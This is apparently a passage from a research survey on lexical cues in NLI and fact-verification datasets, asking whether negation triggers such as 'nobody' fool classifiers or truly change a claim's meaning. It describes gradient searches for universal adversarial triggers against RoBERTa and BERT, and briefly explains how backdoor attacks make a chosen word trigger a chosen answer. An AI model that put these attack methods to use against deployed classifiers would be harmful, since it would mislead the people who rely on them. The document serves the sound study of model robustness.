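The procedure turned 239 original pairs into 956. Two people labelled a random 285 of them and agreed with the intended label in 94% of cases, compared with the 50% expected from guessing between the two labels.

| Model | FEVER development set, supported and refuted claims | Symmetric test set |
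|---|---|---|
| NSMN | 81.8% | 58.7% |
| ESIM | 80.8% | 55.9% |
| BERT | 86.2% | 58.3% |

Reliance on cues in the wording is probably the main cause of the drop in performance, but it may not explain all of it. Much of the new evidence is false in the real world, and BERT was pretrained partly on Wikipedia, so it may have given too little weight to evidence such as a statement that Aristotle never saw Athens. But ESIM had no such pretraining, only vectors for single words, and its performance dropped about as much.

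The symmetric set leaves out the "not enough info" label, which the wording of a claim gives away less often. Schuster and colleagues estimate that telltale phrases could affect 34.3% of refuted claims in the development set but only 16.2% of claims with too little information. The evidence can also give this label away. Annotators recorded no evidence for such claims, so Thorne and colleagues supplied some for training, either a random Wikipedia sentence or one from the page that best matched the claim. In *Evidence Absence Is Not Evidence Insufficiency*, Qiu, Han and Huang (2026) trained a simple word-based classifier on FEVER claims, with a fixed placeholder in place of the missing evidence. It identified the "not enough info" cases perfectly when the test used the placeholder too, and missed every one when the test used related but inconclusive sentences. This giveaway is unrelated to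 negation, and a claim-only test would not detect it because it is in the evidence.

### When language models write the sentences

Proebsting and Poliak (2025), in *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text*, repeated the SNLI writing task with language models in place of people. GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mistral 7B, all from 2023, received the original instructions, and each wrote hypotheses for a third of SNLI's training captions. A hypothesis-only BERT scored between 86% and 96% when predicting labels from the models' sentences, compared with 72% for sentences written by people. A simpler classifier using only ten chosen words scored above 60% on each model's data but barely above chance on SNLI.

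So the writing task produces words that give away the label whoever does the writing, but whether those include negation words depends on the writer. Proebsting and Poliak list the ten most frequent words that mark a contradiction at least 80% of the time in each dataset. Their SNLI list includes "Nobody" (93% of 592 uses) and "No". Mistral's includes "not" (94% of 8,068) and "no". GPT-4's and Llama's lists don't include "not", "no" or "nobody". GPT-4 often moved people somewhere else, and wrote "swimming in a pool" more than 10,000 times. Llama often wrote about celebrities and autographs. A classifier trained on GPT-4's sentences might be easier to trigger with "swimming" than with "nobody".

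The comparison is limited because Proebsting and Poliak used a single prompt, and two of the words that signaled the neutral label in Llama's sentences came from the example in that prompt. The models may also have seen SNLI in training, although their sentences shared few words with the human ones.

### Sentences written for other purposes

If the task creates the cue, the cue should be weaker when nobody has to write a sentence to fit a given label. Multiple Premise Entailment, one of the ten datasets that Poliak and colleagues tested, comes close to meeting this condition. Its hypotheses are simplified photo captions, some from the same photo as the premises and some from another, and people labelled the pairs afterwards. The hypothesis-only model scored 42.4%, the same as always guessing the most common label. None of the ten words most strongly associated with contradiction was a negation,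 and only 51% of the hypotheses containing "sitting", the most frequent of the ten, were labelled contradiction.

That result is weaker than it looks, because the dataset has only 10,000 pairs, which may have been too few for the model to learn from. The hypothesis-only model also did no better than guessing on SICK, a dataset of similar size whose builders altered existing sentences by rule. Yet Gururangan and colleagues cite earlier work that found negation highly predictive of SICK's labels, so a hypothesis-only model can miss a cue that is present. SICK also shows that altering sentences by rule can tie negation to a label without crowd workers writing anything.

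The contrast is clearer in fact verification. Crowd workers again had to negate claims for *HoVer* (2020), a successor to FEVER whose claims need several documents to check. The paper repeats the warning that most claims with a negation word are refuted. The claims in *FaVIQ* (2021) instead come from questions people asked because they wanted to know the answer. In FEVER, the phrases most tied to refuted claims are all negative expressions, such as "is not" and "incapable of". In *FaVIQ*, the corresponding phrases are fragments such as "of the", "the episode" and "started in", none of which negates anything.

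## The view that the claim's meaning has changed

The history of SNLI and FEVER explains why a classifier might react to "none", but not whether the reaction is a mistake. Atanasova and colleagues argued in 2020 that it often isn't, because putting "none" in front of a true claim makes it false. Michel and colleagues had set out a rule for translation systems a year earlier that an attack must preserve the meaning of its input, and Atanasova and colleagues applied it to universal triggers.

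### A score for preserved meaning

Michel and colleagues score an attack with two measures. The first, *s*, is the similarity between the original input and the altered one, from 0 to 1. The second, *d*, is the share of the translation's quality that the attack removes:

*d* = ( *q* − *q*′ ) / *q*

Here *q* is how closely the system's translation of the original input matches a human translation, and *q*′ is the same measure for the altered input. If the alteration improves the translation, *d* is zero. The attack's success is measured by *S* = *s* + *d*, and an attack succeeds when *S* is above 1, or equivalently when *d* > 1 − *s*. The translation therefore has to lose more meaning than the input did. An edit that removes all of the input's meaning has *s* = 0 and cannot succeed, however bad the translation becomes.

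They propose a six-point scale for human judgements of *s*. A pair of sentences gets 5 if the meaning is essentially equal and both are well formed, 4 if the meaning is equal but some expressions are unnatural, 1 if only the topic is the same, and 0 if the meanings are completely different or one sentence is meaningless. The scale doesn't solve the "nobody" problem, because "nobody a woman makes a purchase" might get a 4 if the first word is read as a slip and a 1 if it is read as a denial.

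Human judges are slow and expensive, so Michel and colleagues mostly used chrF, which automatically scores two sentences on the short runs of characters they share. On one French-to-English system, an attack that could replace any three words had an *s* of 0.743 and a *d* of 0.256. These add up to 0.999, so the attack damaged the French about as much as the English. An attack that only swapped letters inside words scored 0.866 and 0.236, for a total of 1.102, and passed.

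The same experiments also tested training that ignores the rule. Training the system only on French sentences with freely replaced words, while keeping the old translations as the right answers, lowered its chrF score on ordinary text from 55.67 to 53.39. Training on sentences with swapped letters instead gave a score of 55.60. The researchers attribute the loss to training pairs in which the translation no longer fits the altered sentence.

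Neither part of the score is easy to apply to negation. Adding "not" to a sentence leaves nearly all its runs of characters intact, so chrF would barely drop. A classifier's answer is either right or wrong, so *d* is 1 whenever the label flips, and *S* goes above 1 if the altered input keeps any similarity to the original. Michel and colleagues say that the threshold would have to change for classification, but they don't propose a new one.

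Some researchers avoid the problem by not using negation words as triggers in backdoor attacks. In a backdoor attack, someone tampers with a model's training so that a chosen trigger later produces a chosen answer. Sun (2020), in *Natural Backdoor Attacks on NLP Models*, rules out negation words because a single "not" can change the meaning of a whole sentence, and *On-policy distillation as a Backdoor Propagation Channel* (2026) also excludes words in negation expressions. This barely limits a backdoor attacker, since training can make almost any word into a trigger. But someone attacking a finished classifier has to use words it already responds to, and in FEVER those include negations.

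### "None" in front of a supported claim

One of the claims in the paper by Atanasova and colleagues is "Cyprus is a major tourist destination", and the evidence is a sentence with almost the same wording. If an attacker puts "none" in front of the claim, a reader trying to make sense of the result will probably take it as a denial that Cyprus is a major tourist destination. The evidence contradicts that denial, so a classifier that answers "refuted" is right.

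They write that the new claim is "in fact a valid 'REFUTES' claim". They make the same point about NLI and about the triggers of Wallace and colleagues, writing that the model's prediction "remains correct" after the meaning changes. Wright (2022), one of the three authors, repeats in the thesis *Machine Understanding of Scientific Language* that such triggers tend to "truly flip the input label".

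They are more careful when discussing their results, where they hypothesize that the best triggers succeed "partly" by flipping the meaning of the text. This weaker claim is easier to defend because some of the model's answers can be real errors while others are correct.

### What the search found on FEVER

Atanasova and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa on FEVER. They gave it the annotators' evidence for supported and refuted claims, and automatically retrieved sentences for the rest. They then used the gradient search that Wallace's group had run on SNLI to look for single words that, placed in front of a claim, would change the model's label. They searched for triggers from each of the three labels to each of the other two, six directions in all.

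They report F1 instead of accuracy. F1 combines precision *p*, the share of a label's predictions that are right, with recall *r*, the share of that label's claims that the model finds:

F1 = 2*pr* / (*p* + *r*)

A second RoBERTa model, fine-tuned to rate how similar two sentences are in meaning, compared each claim with and without its trigger. The nominal maximum score is 5, but unaltered claims average 5.1, apparently because nothing caps the model's output. The table gives averages over the ten best triggers in each direction. "Plain" is the original search, and "similarity" is the modified search described below.

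| Direction | F1, no trigger | F1, plain | F1, similarity | Rating, plain | Rating, similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supported to refuted | 0.938 | 0.060 | 0.702 | 4.270 | 4.629 |
| Supported to not enough info | 0.938 | 0.611 | 0.717 | 4.502 | 4.722 |
| Refuted to supported | 0.846 | 0.749 | 0.778 | 4.738 | 4.814 |
| Refuted to not enough info | 0.846 | 0.715 | 0.779 | 4.795 | 4.855 |
| Not enough info to refuted | 0.817 | 0.685 | 0.780 | 4.378 | 4.894 |
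| Not enough info to supported | 0.817 | 0.793 | 0.821 | 4.832 | 4.800 |

The plain search lowers F1 by far the most in the direction from supported to refuted, where the similarity rating also falls furthest. On supported claims, F1 drops from 0.938 to 0.017 with "nothing" and to 0.036 with "nobody". Eight of the 18 triggers that make up the top three in each direction are negation words. Atanasova and colleagues take this pattern as a sign that the triggers work by reversing the claim.

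The results on claims without enough evidence give this view some support. Denying such a claim should not normally change its label, so a classifier that treated "nothing" as a denial would keep its answer. RoBERTa mostly does, unlike the older attention model on SNLI's neutral pairs. Adding "nothing" lowers RoBERTa's F1 on these claims only from 0.817 to 0.638. Its reaction to the word therefore seems to depend on the evidence as well, although it may just be responding to the loosely related sentences that come with such claims.

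Evidence that refutes a claim supports its denial, so a classifier that read "nothing" as a denial should label a refuted claim as supported once the word is added. But the top three triggers for changing refuted to supported are "some", "Sometimes" and "Some", and the ten best leave an average F1 of 0.749, with little variation among them. If "nothing" had worked nearly as well on refuted claims as on supported ones, the search would probably have returned it. "Refuted" may well be the correct answer for a supported claim that begins with "nobody", but RoBERTa does not appear to reach that answer by working out what the new sentence denies.

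The F1 scores also don't establish that the predictions are correct. They measure how far a trigger drives the model from the original label, but not which label it predicts instead. "Nothing", for example, is among the top three triggers from "not enough info" towards both of the other labels, with the same F1 of 0.638 in each list. "None", the paper's main example, is in the top three only as a trigger from "supported" towards "not enough info". If RoBERTa does predict "not enough info" after "none" is added, it is wrong even on the reading that Atanasova and colleagues favour.

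The most effective trigger is "only", which is not a negation word. The paper's main text attributes the lowest F1, 0.014, to a negation word, but the appendix gives that score to "only". Adding "only" can certainly change a claim's meaning. "Only Cyprus is a major tourist destination" means that nowhere else is one, which is false. But a sentence about Cyprus alone does not refute it, so a careful reader with just that evidence would choose "not enough info". The view can therefore account for "only" if it holds that triggers change the correct label in some way, but not if it holds that they turn supported claims into refuted ones.

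### Searching for words that keep the meaning

To find triggers that leave the label alone, Atanasova and colleagues added a second aim to the search. It now looks for the word *w* that minimises a sum of two estimates:

( *e*_w − *e*_t )ᵀ ∇*L* + ( *o*_w − *o*_t )ᵀ ∇*L*′

- *e*_w and *e*_t are the fact-checker's embeddings of the candidate word and of the current trigger.
- *L* is the fact-checker's loss for the target label, and ∇*L* is its gradient, so the first product is the estimate that the original search already used.
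- *o*_w and *o*_t are the same two words' embeddings in the similarity model.
- *L*′ is that model's loss for a perfect rating of 5 between the claim with the trigger and the claim without it. The second product estimates how much the new word would hurt the rating.

They scaled both losses to between 0 and 1, then weighted the fact-checker's loss at 0.6 and the similarity loss at 0.4. With equal weights, the search tended to keep its starting token, since the easiest way to preserve a claim's meaning is to add nothing of substance.

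Suppose, using invented numbers, that "nothing" would lower the fact-checker's loss by 0.9 and raise the similarity loss by 0.8, for a weighted total of −0.54 + 0.32 = −0.22. "Already" would lower the first loss by 0.5 and raise the second by 0.1, for a total of −0.26. The new search would therefore pick "already", where the plain search would pick "nothing". But a third word that lowered the first loss by 0.9 and raised the second by 0.6 would total −0.30 and beat both, so the objective discourages changes of meaning but does not forbid them.

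In the experiment, average F1 from supported to refuted rose from 0.060 to 0.702, which means that the attack lost most of its force. The similarity rating rose in five of the six directions. These are some of the triggers for supported claims, whose F1 is 0.938 with no trigger:

| Trigger | Search | F1 | Similarity rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| only | plain | 0.014 | 4.628 |
| nothing | plain | 0.017 | 4.286 |
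| nobody | plain | 0.036 | 4.167 |
| none | plain | 0.071 | 4.016 |
| never | similarity | 0.048 | 4.267 |
| always | similarity | 0.299 | 4.774 |
| every | similarity | 0.637 | 4.612 |
| investors | similarity | 0.696 | 4.920 |
| didn | similarity | 0.719 | 4.986 |

"Never" passed with an F1 of 0.048 and a slightly lower rating than "nothing". The new top 18 includes one negation word according to the main text and two according to the appendix. The difference is probably due to "didn", a fragment of "didn't" that may or may not count as a negation word.

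The attack weakened once the search avoided changes of meaning, but this could happen whether the plain triggers had worked by changing the claim's meaning or by fooling the model. Words like "nothing" and "nobody" cause the strongest changes of meaning and are also lexical cues for "refuted", so a search that avoids them loses both. A classifier that reacted only to the cues would have produced much the same rise in F1.

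The rest of the attack is harder to explain as a change in meaning. Putting "Investors" in front of a claim lowers F1 by 0.24. This looks like a real but modest weakness in the model, though without a control using random words, it is unclear how much of the drop any added word would cause.

### Similar sentences with different labels

A more basic problem with the objective is also that similarity is a poor stand-in for an unchanged label. Cao (2025), in *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings*, describes the scale that models of this kind learn to use when rating sentences. On that scale, converted to five points, a 3 means that two texts are roughly equivalent but differ in something important, a 4 means that they differ only in unimportant details, and a 5 means that they are completely equivalent. Cao points out that the scale is mainly about topic and leaves out negation.

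On that scale, the score for every plain trigger in the table above, including the negations, corresponds to an unimportant difference in meaning. Either the similarity model fails to detect when "nobody" reverses a claim, which undermines its use by Atanasova and colleagues to find meaning flips, or the word leaves the claim's meaning mostly intact, contrary to their argument.

Cao's results make the first possibility more likely. One test used the headline "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity", a paraphrase that people had rated 0.96 out of 1 for similarity, and a simple negation of the headline. Eight of nine embedding models placed the negation closer to the headline than the paraphrase was, and the ninth scored them equally. Over a larger set of sentences, the models scored a sentence and its negation as about as similar as pairs that people rated between 0.6 and 0.8. The FEVER experiment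 used a different model, but that model learned from ratings in the same benchmark.

The word "only" is another reason for caution, because it can plainly change the correct label, and its rating of 4.628 is almost exactly the average for the supported-to-refuted triggers that the similarity search returned.

In their abstract, Atanasova and colleagues describe the second model as an NLI model that checks for entailment, but their method uses the similarity model. An entailment check would address the question more directly, since it tests whether the old claim still implies the new one, though it would rely on the kind of classifier that the trigger word "nobody" is supposed to fool.

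### Whole claims written around a trigger

Atanasova and colleagues also object that prepending triggers produces nonsense. To get readable claims, they used GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, to write new ones that contain a trigger. They fine-tuned it on FEVER with the evidence and five words as input and the claim as output. One of the five words came from the real claim and the other four were random, so GPT-2 learned to pick the word that fits. For the attack, they replaced all five with triggers. They then kept only claims that contained a trigger and that an NLI model trained on SNLI classified as having the intended label.

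This produced 156 claims from the plain triggers and 156 from the similarity triggers. Each set had 52 claims intended for each label. Two annotators rated each claim's quality from 1 to 5 and decided its label, and a third settled disagreements.

| Triggers used | Average quality | Match with intended labels (F1) | Fact-checker's F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 4.33 | 0.566 | 0.534 |
| Similarity | 4.63 | 0.607 | 0.635 |

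The fact-checker's F1 on ordinary FEVER claims was 0.866, so both sets gave it trouble. (The paper puts the second drop at 23.8%, but its own scores work out at about 27%.)

A change of meaning cannot explain some of the mistakes. The fact-checker got the claim "Cyprus is a major tourist destination" wrong, although this is explicit in the evidence. It also got "Kamala Harris did not defeat Sanchez, 61.6% to 38.4%" wrong, although the evidence lists that exact result as a Harris victory. That claim is refuted and contains "did not", so a classifier that simply followed FEVER's association between negation and refuted claims would have got it right.

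The averages are harder to interpret. The two annotators' agreement on the labels was 0.38 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance level. With that much disagreement about the correct label, some of the fact-checker's errors may be defensible. Atanasova and colleagues also had no comparison set of GPT-2 claims written around ordinary words, so GPT-2's writing, rather than the triggers, may have caused part of the drop.

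The generated claims often missed their intended labels, too. In the plain set, 85 claims ended up labelled "not enough info" instead of the intended 52. Song and colleagues later described this attack as "label-consistent", which overstates how well the claims match their intended labels (an F1 of about 0.6). The filter may be part of the cause, because a model trained on SNLI could itself respond to negation words when it checks a label.

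### The claims that went unlabelled

Atanasova and colleagues call the prepended claims both nonsensical and validly refuted. These descriptions are in tension, because evidence can refute a claim only if the claim has a meaning. One way to reconcile them is to suppose that most readers understand the ungrammatical claims as denials. That is plausible for "none" or "nobody", but the experiment did not test how readers interpret the claims.

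Testing whether altered claims keep their labels isn't difficult. *LLM-Based Adversarial Persuasion Attacks on Fact-Checking Systems* (2026) had a language model rewrite claims with 23 persuasion techniques, and annotators checked 690 of the rewritten claims against the original labels. The study kept only the 15 techniques that preserved the label in more than 80% of cases, and about 90% of the claims written with those techniques kept their label. In the FEVER trigger study, annotators saw only the 312 claims that GPT-2 had written, and none of the supported claims with "none" in front.

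## The view that negation is real evidence but never enough

The FEVER experiment has no labels for those claims, so it cannot show how much a negation word contributes to the correct answer. Joshi and colleagues studied the question in ordinary sentences, where the negation word occurs naturally. They asked what changing that one word would do to the correct label, and concluded that researchers had been calling two very different kinds of feature "spurious".

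A director's name in a film review is irrelevant to the label, so a review that calls Spielberg's new film brilliant stays positive with any other name in it. But the hypothesis "The differential will not grow" contradicts the premise "The differential compounds to a hefty sum over time" because of the word "not". A reader who saw a blank in its place could not determine the label, and neither could a model that ignored the word.

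### Necessity and sufficiency

Joshi and colleagues express the difference with two probabilities from research on causation. For a word *w* and a label *y*:

PN(*w*, *y*) = *p*( *Y*(replace *w*) ≠ *y* | *w* present, *Y* = *y* )

PS(*w*, *y*) = *p*( *Y*(put in *w*) = *y* | *w* absent, *Y* ≠ *y* )

*Y* is the correct label of the original text, and *Y*(…) is the correct label after the edit in brackets. The probability of necessity (PN) of "not" for contradiction is the chance that the label of a contradiction containing "not" changes when another word that fits the sentence replaces "not". The probability of sufficiency (PS) is the chance that adding "not" to a pair that lacks it and is not a contradiction makes the pair a contradiction.

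Both are averages, and individual pairs can differ from them. If the premise says that a woman was happy and the hypothesis says that she angrily remarked "This will not work!", the contradiction comes from "angrily" and would remain if "not" were removed.

Joshi and colleagues define a feature's spuriousness as 1 − PS, where PS is its probability of sufficiency. They admit that this definition is strict, since context can alter the effect of almost any word. A director's name is spurious and irrelevant because its PS and its probability of necessity (PN) are both about zero. They classify negation as spurious but necessary, with a high PN and a low PS. They therefore call negation spurious but reject the usual conclusion that a model should ignore it.

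To estimate PN, they had a language model fill the gap left by the original word, then labelled the results themselves. The estimates were 0.8 for negation, 0.7 for lexical overlap (the hypothesis reusing the premise's words) and 0 for punctuation. They used only 20 examples. Even if all 20 contained negation, sampling error would make any value from about 0.6 to 0.9 plausible for negation.

They did not estimate PS, the quantity that matters most for the trigger attack. Putting "nobody" into a pair that is not a contradiction is almost exactly the edit that PS describes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a negation word turns 80 of 100 entailment pairs into contradictions but only 5 of 100 neutral pairs. Its PS is then 85/200, or about 0.43, which is not low, and on the entailment pairs alone it is 0.8. So negation could predict the label poorly in general and still determine it in most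 of the pairs that Wallace and colleagues attacked.

### Right and wrong answers from the same cue

A single correct prediction reveals little about how a classifier reached it. *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* tests two classifiers, one with ordinary training and one trained to rely less on cues, on the pair "A person is sleeping" and "Nobody is sleeping". Both correctly answered "contradiction". The paper also reports a hypothesis-only model's confidence as 0.91 for pairs of this kind. The word "nobody" alone would therefore have been enough to produce the right answer, but the classifiers may still have compared the sentences.

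We can tell the two explanations apart by changing one sentence at a time. The first row below is the published pair, and the others are variations on it.

| Premise | Hypothesis | Correct label | Answer from "nobody" alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person is sleeping | Nobody is sleeping | contradiction | contradiction |
| A person is lying on a bed | Nobody is sleeping | neutral | contradiction |
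| Everyone is awake | Nobody is sleeping | entailment | contradiction |
| A person is sleeping | Somebody is sleeping | entailment | (no cue) |

The last row shows that "nobody" is necessary in the original pair, because replacing it changes the label. The second and third rows show that it is not sufficient, because the label depends on the premise. A model that follows the cue gets the first row right for a bad reason and the next two wrong.

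In an example from the same paper, the premise entails "A person is happy". The classifier with ordinary training labelled "A person is not sad" a contradiction, although the correct label is entailment. This is one invented sentence, so it illustrates the error but doesn't show how common it is.

Joshi and colleagues point out that replacing a negation word tests only whether the word is necessary. To test whether a model treats it as sufficient, the experimenter must keep the word and change the rest of the text, which places new demands on the model. In the third row above, for example, the model has to know that people who are awake are not asleep, and it could fail because it lacks that knowledge.

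They demonstrated the problem with lexical overlap. Among high-overlap pairs whose label was not entailment, RoBERTa-large, trained on MultiNLI, got 93.6% right in MultiNLI's development set but only 56.2% in HANS, a test set built to catch reliance on overlap. HANS uses constructions that are rare in MultiNLI, such as passive sentences and sentences beginning with "probably", so the lower score may partly reflect unfamiliar grammar. A test of negation that uses unusual premises would be open to the same doubt.

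### The case for making every word uninformative

Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, set a much stricter standard. They argue that in a task that requires understanding language, no single word should give any information about the label, so with *k* labels, *p*(*y* | *w*) should be 1/*k* for every word *w*. They call tasks that satisfy this condition competency problems. Even "amazing" in a film review should be uninformative, because it can appear in a negated or sarcastic sentence. They count "not" in NLI among the problem cases, alongside "cat" and "sleeping".

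The argument has more intuitive appeal for NLI than for film reviews. "Amazing" usually expresses approval, but a reader who sees "nobody" in a hypothesis can't infer from that word how the hypothesis relates to a premise they haven't read.

Their test measures how far a word departs from the standard:

*z* = ( *p̂* − *p*₀ ) / √( *p*₀(1 − *p*₀) / *n* )

Here *n* is the number of times the word occurs, *p̂* is the share of those occurrences that have a given label, and *p*₀ is the share expected if the word were uninformative. For SNLI, *p*₀ is 1/3.

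*Stubborn Lexical Bias in Data and Models* (Serrano, Dodge and Smith, 2023) gives the counts for "nobody". In SNLI's training data, it appears in 2,368 contradictions and 13 other pairs, so *n* = 2,381 and *p̂* = 0.9945. The denominator is √( (1/3 × 2/3) / 2,381 ) = 0.00966, so *z* = (0.9945 − 0.3333) / 0.00966, or about 68. Gardner and colleagues' cut-off, for a significance level of 0.01 corrected for testing 28,000 words, is about 5. "Nobody" would have exceeded it even if only 38% of its occurrences had been in contradictions.

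Unlike PMI, *z* grows with the number of occurrences as well as the size of the imbalance. A word with 35% of its occurrences in one class, barely above a third, passes the cut-off once it occurs about 20,000 times. The words with the highest *z* for the neutral label are "for" and "to". The test therefore finds imbalances too small to make a word a universal trigger. Like PMI, it does not distinguish an accident of data collection from an effect of meaning.

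Gardner and colleagues also tested whether models learn the imbalances. They gave ALBERT, a relative of BERT trained on SNLI, single words as input and left the other sentence empty. The 50 words with the highest *z* for contradiction raised its probability for that label by 12.5 percentage points more than the 50 with the lowest, so the model had clearly learned to associate individual words with contradiction. But even a model that combines words properly has to rely on its expectations when it has no other text, so the experiment does not show that ALBERT would ignore a premise if it had one.

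### Balanced data in which negation still matters

The two positions are less opposed than they appear. Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, distinguishes two properties that researchers often conflate. A word is uninformative if each label is as likely with the word as without it. The label is invariant to the word if changing the word never changes the label. Eisenstein uses an invented grammar of restaurant reviews to show that neither property guarantees the other.

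Suppose a dataset has equal numbers of positive and negative reviews. Of the positive ones, 90% use "is" with a favourable adjective ("the pizza is delicious") and 10% use "isn't" with an unfavourable one ("the pizza isn't disappointing"). Of the negative ones, 90% use "is" with an unfavourable adjective and 10% use "isn't" with a favourable one. "Isn't" appears in a tenth of each group, so its presence alone doesn't help predict the label. Yet changing "isn't" to "is" reverses the sentiment of every review that contains it.

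The adjectives are still informative in this dataset, since 90% of reviews with a favourable adjective are positive. Making them uninformative too would require negation in half of all reviews, which is very unlike how people write. Eisenstein concludes that full balance will be extremely rare in practice, and that one needs knowledge of the task to tell which correlations are harmful.

The symmetric test set that Schuster and colleagues built for FEVER is a real example of this. "Did not" is uninformative there, but deleting it from "Aristotle did not visit Athens" still reverses the claim. Joshi and colleagues write that neither uninformativeness nor invariance holds for necessary features. They are right about invariance, but a balanced dataset can make a necessary word uninformative.

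Eisenstein's grammar also raises a difficulty for Joshi and colleagues. Changing either the adjective or the negation can reverse the label, and Eisenstein says that singling out negation needs an extra justification. The same applies to necessity. If a caption mentions two dogs running and the hypothesis says that two cats are running, changing "cats" to "dogs" changes the label, so "cats" can be necessary too. "Nobody" differs from "cats" as a trigger because putting "nobody" in front of a true sentence plausibly denies it. That is a difference in sufficiency, which Joshi and colleagues did not measure.

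Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022), in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, doubt that balancing is the right goal at all. They note that "not" might count as a genuine sign of contradiction, and they give two small examples of what balancing does:

- **Balancing too little.** The training phrases are "very good" (positive), "very bad" (negative), "not good" (negative) and "not bad" (positive). Each word appears once with each label. A model can still memorise the four two-word phrases, and it may then call "not very good" positive because it contains "very good".
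- **Balancing too much.** If every two-word combination also has to appear equally often with each label, "not good" must be positive as often as negative. The data then contain nothing from which to learn what "not" does.

Serrano and colleagues found the first problem in SNLI. They reweighted the training pairs to even out the labels for 3,866 words at once. The average deviation from an even split fell from 0.057 to 0.040 for single words but rose from 0.059 to 0.122 for a sample of 200 two-word phrases. Models trained on the reweighted pairs kept much of their bias.

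Schwartz and Stanovsky accept that balancing removes some harmful correlations, but they prefer to train models on richer contexts, including negation, and to let them abstain when the text leaves the answer open. They also defend default interpretations, because people rely on them whenever a text leaves something out. On this view, a classifier may reasonably favour "contradiction" when "nobody" appears, as long as the premise can override that default.

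### Should a prediction stay the same or change?

*Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* (2021) describes two kinds of test. An invariance test makes a change that should not affect the label, and the model passes if its answer stays the same. A sensitivity test makes a small change that should reverse the label, and the model passes if its answer changes. Wallace and colleagues scored "nobody" as if it were an invariance test, while Atanasova and colleagues' argument would make it a sensitivity test. If negation is necessary but not sufficient, neither way of scoring is right for all pairs, because the same word should change some answers but not others.

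Bansal and Sharma (2023), in *Controlling Learned Effects to Reduce Spurious Correlations in Text Classifiers*, turn this into a training target. They argue that a feature's effect on the model should equal its true effect on the label, which may not be zero, and they name negation words in NLI as a relevant feature. Their method penalises the squared gap

( *f*(*X*, 1) − *f*(*X*, 0) − *τ* )²

where *f*(*X*, 1) and *f*(*X*, 0) are the model's outputs for the text *X* with and without the feature, and *τ* is the estimated true effect. Their experiments covered toxic comments and film reviews, not NLI.

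A single *τ* fits negation badly. In the invented example above, adding the word should raise the rate of contradictions by 80 points on entailment pairs and 5 on neutral pairs, an average of 42.5. A model that raised the probability of contradiction by 42.5 points on every pair would satisfy the formula but be wrong about both groups.

Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) challenge the view most directly in *UNMASK*. They contrast negation in NLI with sentiment words in reviews, and say that negation is logically independent of the inference relation. This makes sense if "negation" means the word and not the idea. "The differential will not grow" and "The differential will stay the same or shrink" mean the same thing, so they have the same relation to any premise, although only one contains "not".

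They tested models with edits of this type. A language model rewrote MultiNLI hypotheses to remove the negation words while keeping the label, and a second model checked the result. The probability that the tested models gave to contradiction fell by 7.9 percentage points on average, and the effect was reliable for both BERT and RoBERTa. A model that responded only to meaning should have shown no drop. The 7.9 points are an upper limit on the effect of negation, because the edits often removed other cues too, and 6 of 100 audited edits had changed the label.

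This result is compatible with the PN estimate of 0.8 because Ravuru and Srivastava held the meaning fixed when they changed the word, while Joshi and colleagues let it change. Together the experiments suggest that negation words usually matter to the correct label and that classifiers also give them some weight beyond what their meaning justifies.

### Predictions that set this view apart

Someone who holds this view can agree with Wallace and colleagues that skewed training data lead classifiers to give too much weight to "nobody", and with Atanasova and colleagues that a changed answer is sometimes correct. But Joshi and colleagues expect even a model trained on balanced data to make errors where negation combines with the rest of the text in a way the model has rarely seen, such as a double negative. Skewed counts alone would not explain these errors, because balancing the data should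 remove them. Nor would a changed meaning, because the changed answers would then be correct. Joshi and colleagues also expect a model to get worse if it loses its information about negation, whereas losing an irrelevant cue should not hurt its performance.

Their cleanest test of how models store such features used sequences of ten numbers. In one task, the label depended on whether the first two numbers matched, and the symbol 2 was irrelevant. In the other, the presence of a 2 reversed the label, much as "not" can reverse the meaning of a sentence. They varied how strongly the 2 correlated with the label. As the correlation weakened, the 2 became harder to detect in the network's internal vectors when it was irrelevant to the task, but it stayed easy to detect when the task required it, even with no correlation.

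They used real sentences to compare necessary features with an artificial irrelevant one, a "!!" added to MultiNLI hypotheses, mostly in neutral pairs. They repeatedly found and removed directions in RoBERTa's vectors that revealed a feature. Removing "!!" barely affected NLI accuracy, while removing lexical overlap caused a large drop on the pairs that went against the usual pattern. When they removed negation, accuracy held up much longer and then fell suddenly. The late fall fits the prediction, but by then the procedure may have removed other useful information.

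They also measured how easily a simple classifier could recover each feature after training with methods meant to break the feature's link with the label. Higher values mean easier recovery.

| Training method | Negation | Lexical overlap | "!!" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 2.6 | 3.5 | 47.6 |
| Subsampling to balance the labels | 2.6 | 3.6 | 10.2 |
| Group-DRO (focus on the worst-performing group) | 2.8 | 4.7 | 14.7 |
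| Product of experts | 2.8 | 4.2 | 42.9 |
| Debiased focal loss | 2.9 | 3.9 | 48.5 |

Negation was at least as easy to recover after every method as before, as the view predicts for a word the model still needs. By contrast, "!!" became much harder to recover after subsampling and Group-DRO, but hardly changed after the other two methods, so a feature's survival in a model's vectors doesn't by itself show that the task requires it.

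## What the correct label is after the word is added

"Nobody a man is outside" is ungrammatical, so its label depends on how a reader repairs it. If "nobody" negated the whole hypothesis, the new label would follow from the old one by simple logic.

### Denying the whole hypothesis

Sentential negation denies a whole sentence, as in "it is not the case that a man is outside". We can work out its effect on the label by treating each sentence as the set of situations in which it is true. Let *P* be the set for the premise *p*, and *H* the set for the hypothesis *h*.

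- *p* entails *h* if every situation in *P* is also in *H*.
- *p* contradicts *h* if no situation in *P* is in *H*.
- The pair is neutral if some situations in *P* are in *H* and others are not.

The denial, not-*h*, is true in exactly the situations outside *H*. Every situation in *P* lies inside *H* exactly when none lies outside it, so *p* entails *h* exactly when *p* contradicts not-*h*. By the same reasoning, *p* contradicts *h* exactly when it entails not-*h*. If *P* has situations both inside and outside *H*, it also has situations on both sides of not-*h*, so a neutral pair stays neutral. (All this assumes that the premise could be true. An impossible premise would entail and contradict everything.)

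The same argument holds for a claim and its evidence in fact verification.

| NLI label | After denying the hypothesis | Fact-verification label | After denying the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| entailment | contradiction | supported | refuted |
| neutral | neutral | not enough info | not enough info |
| contradiction | entailment | refuted | supported |

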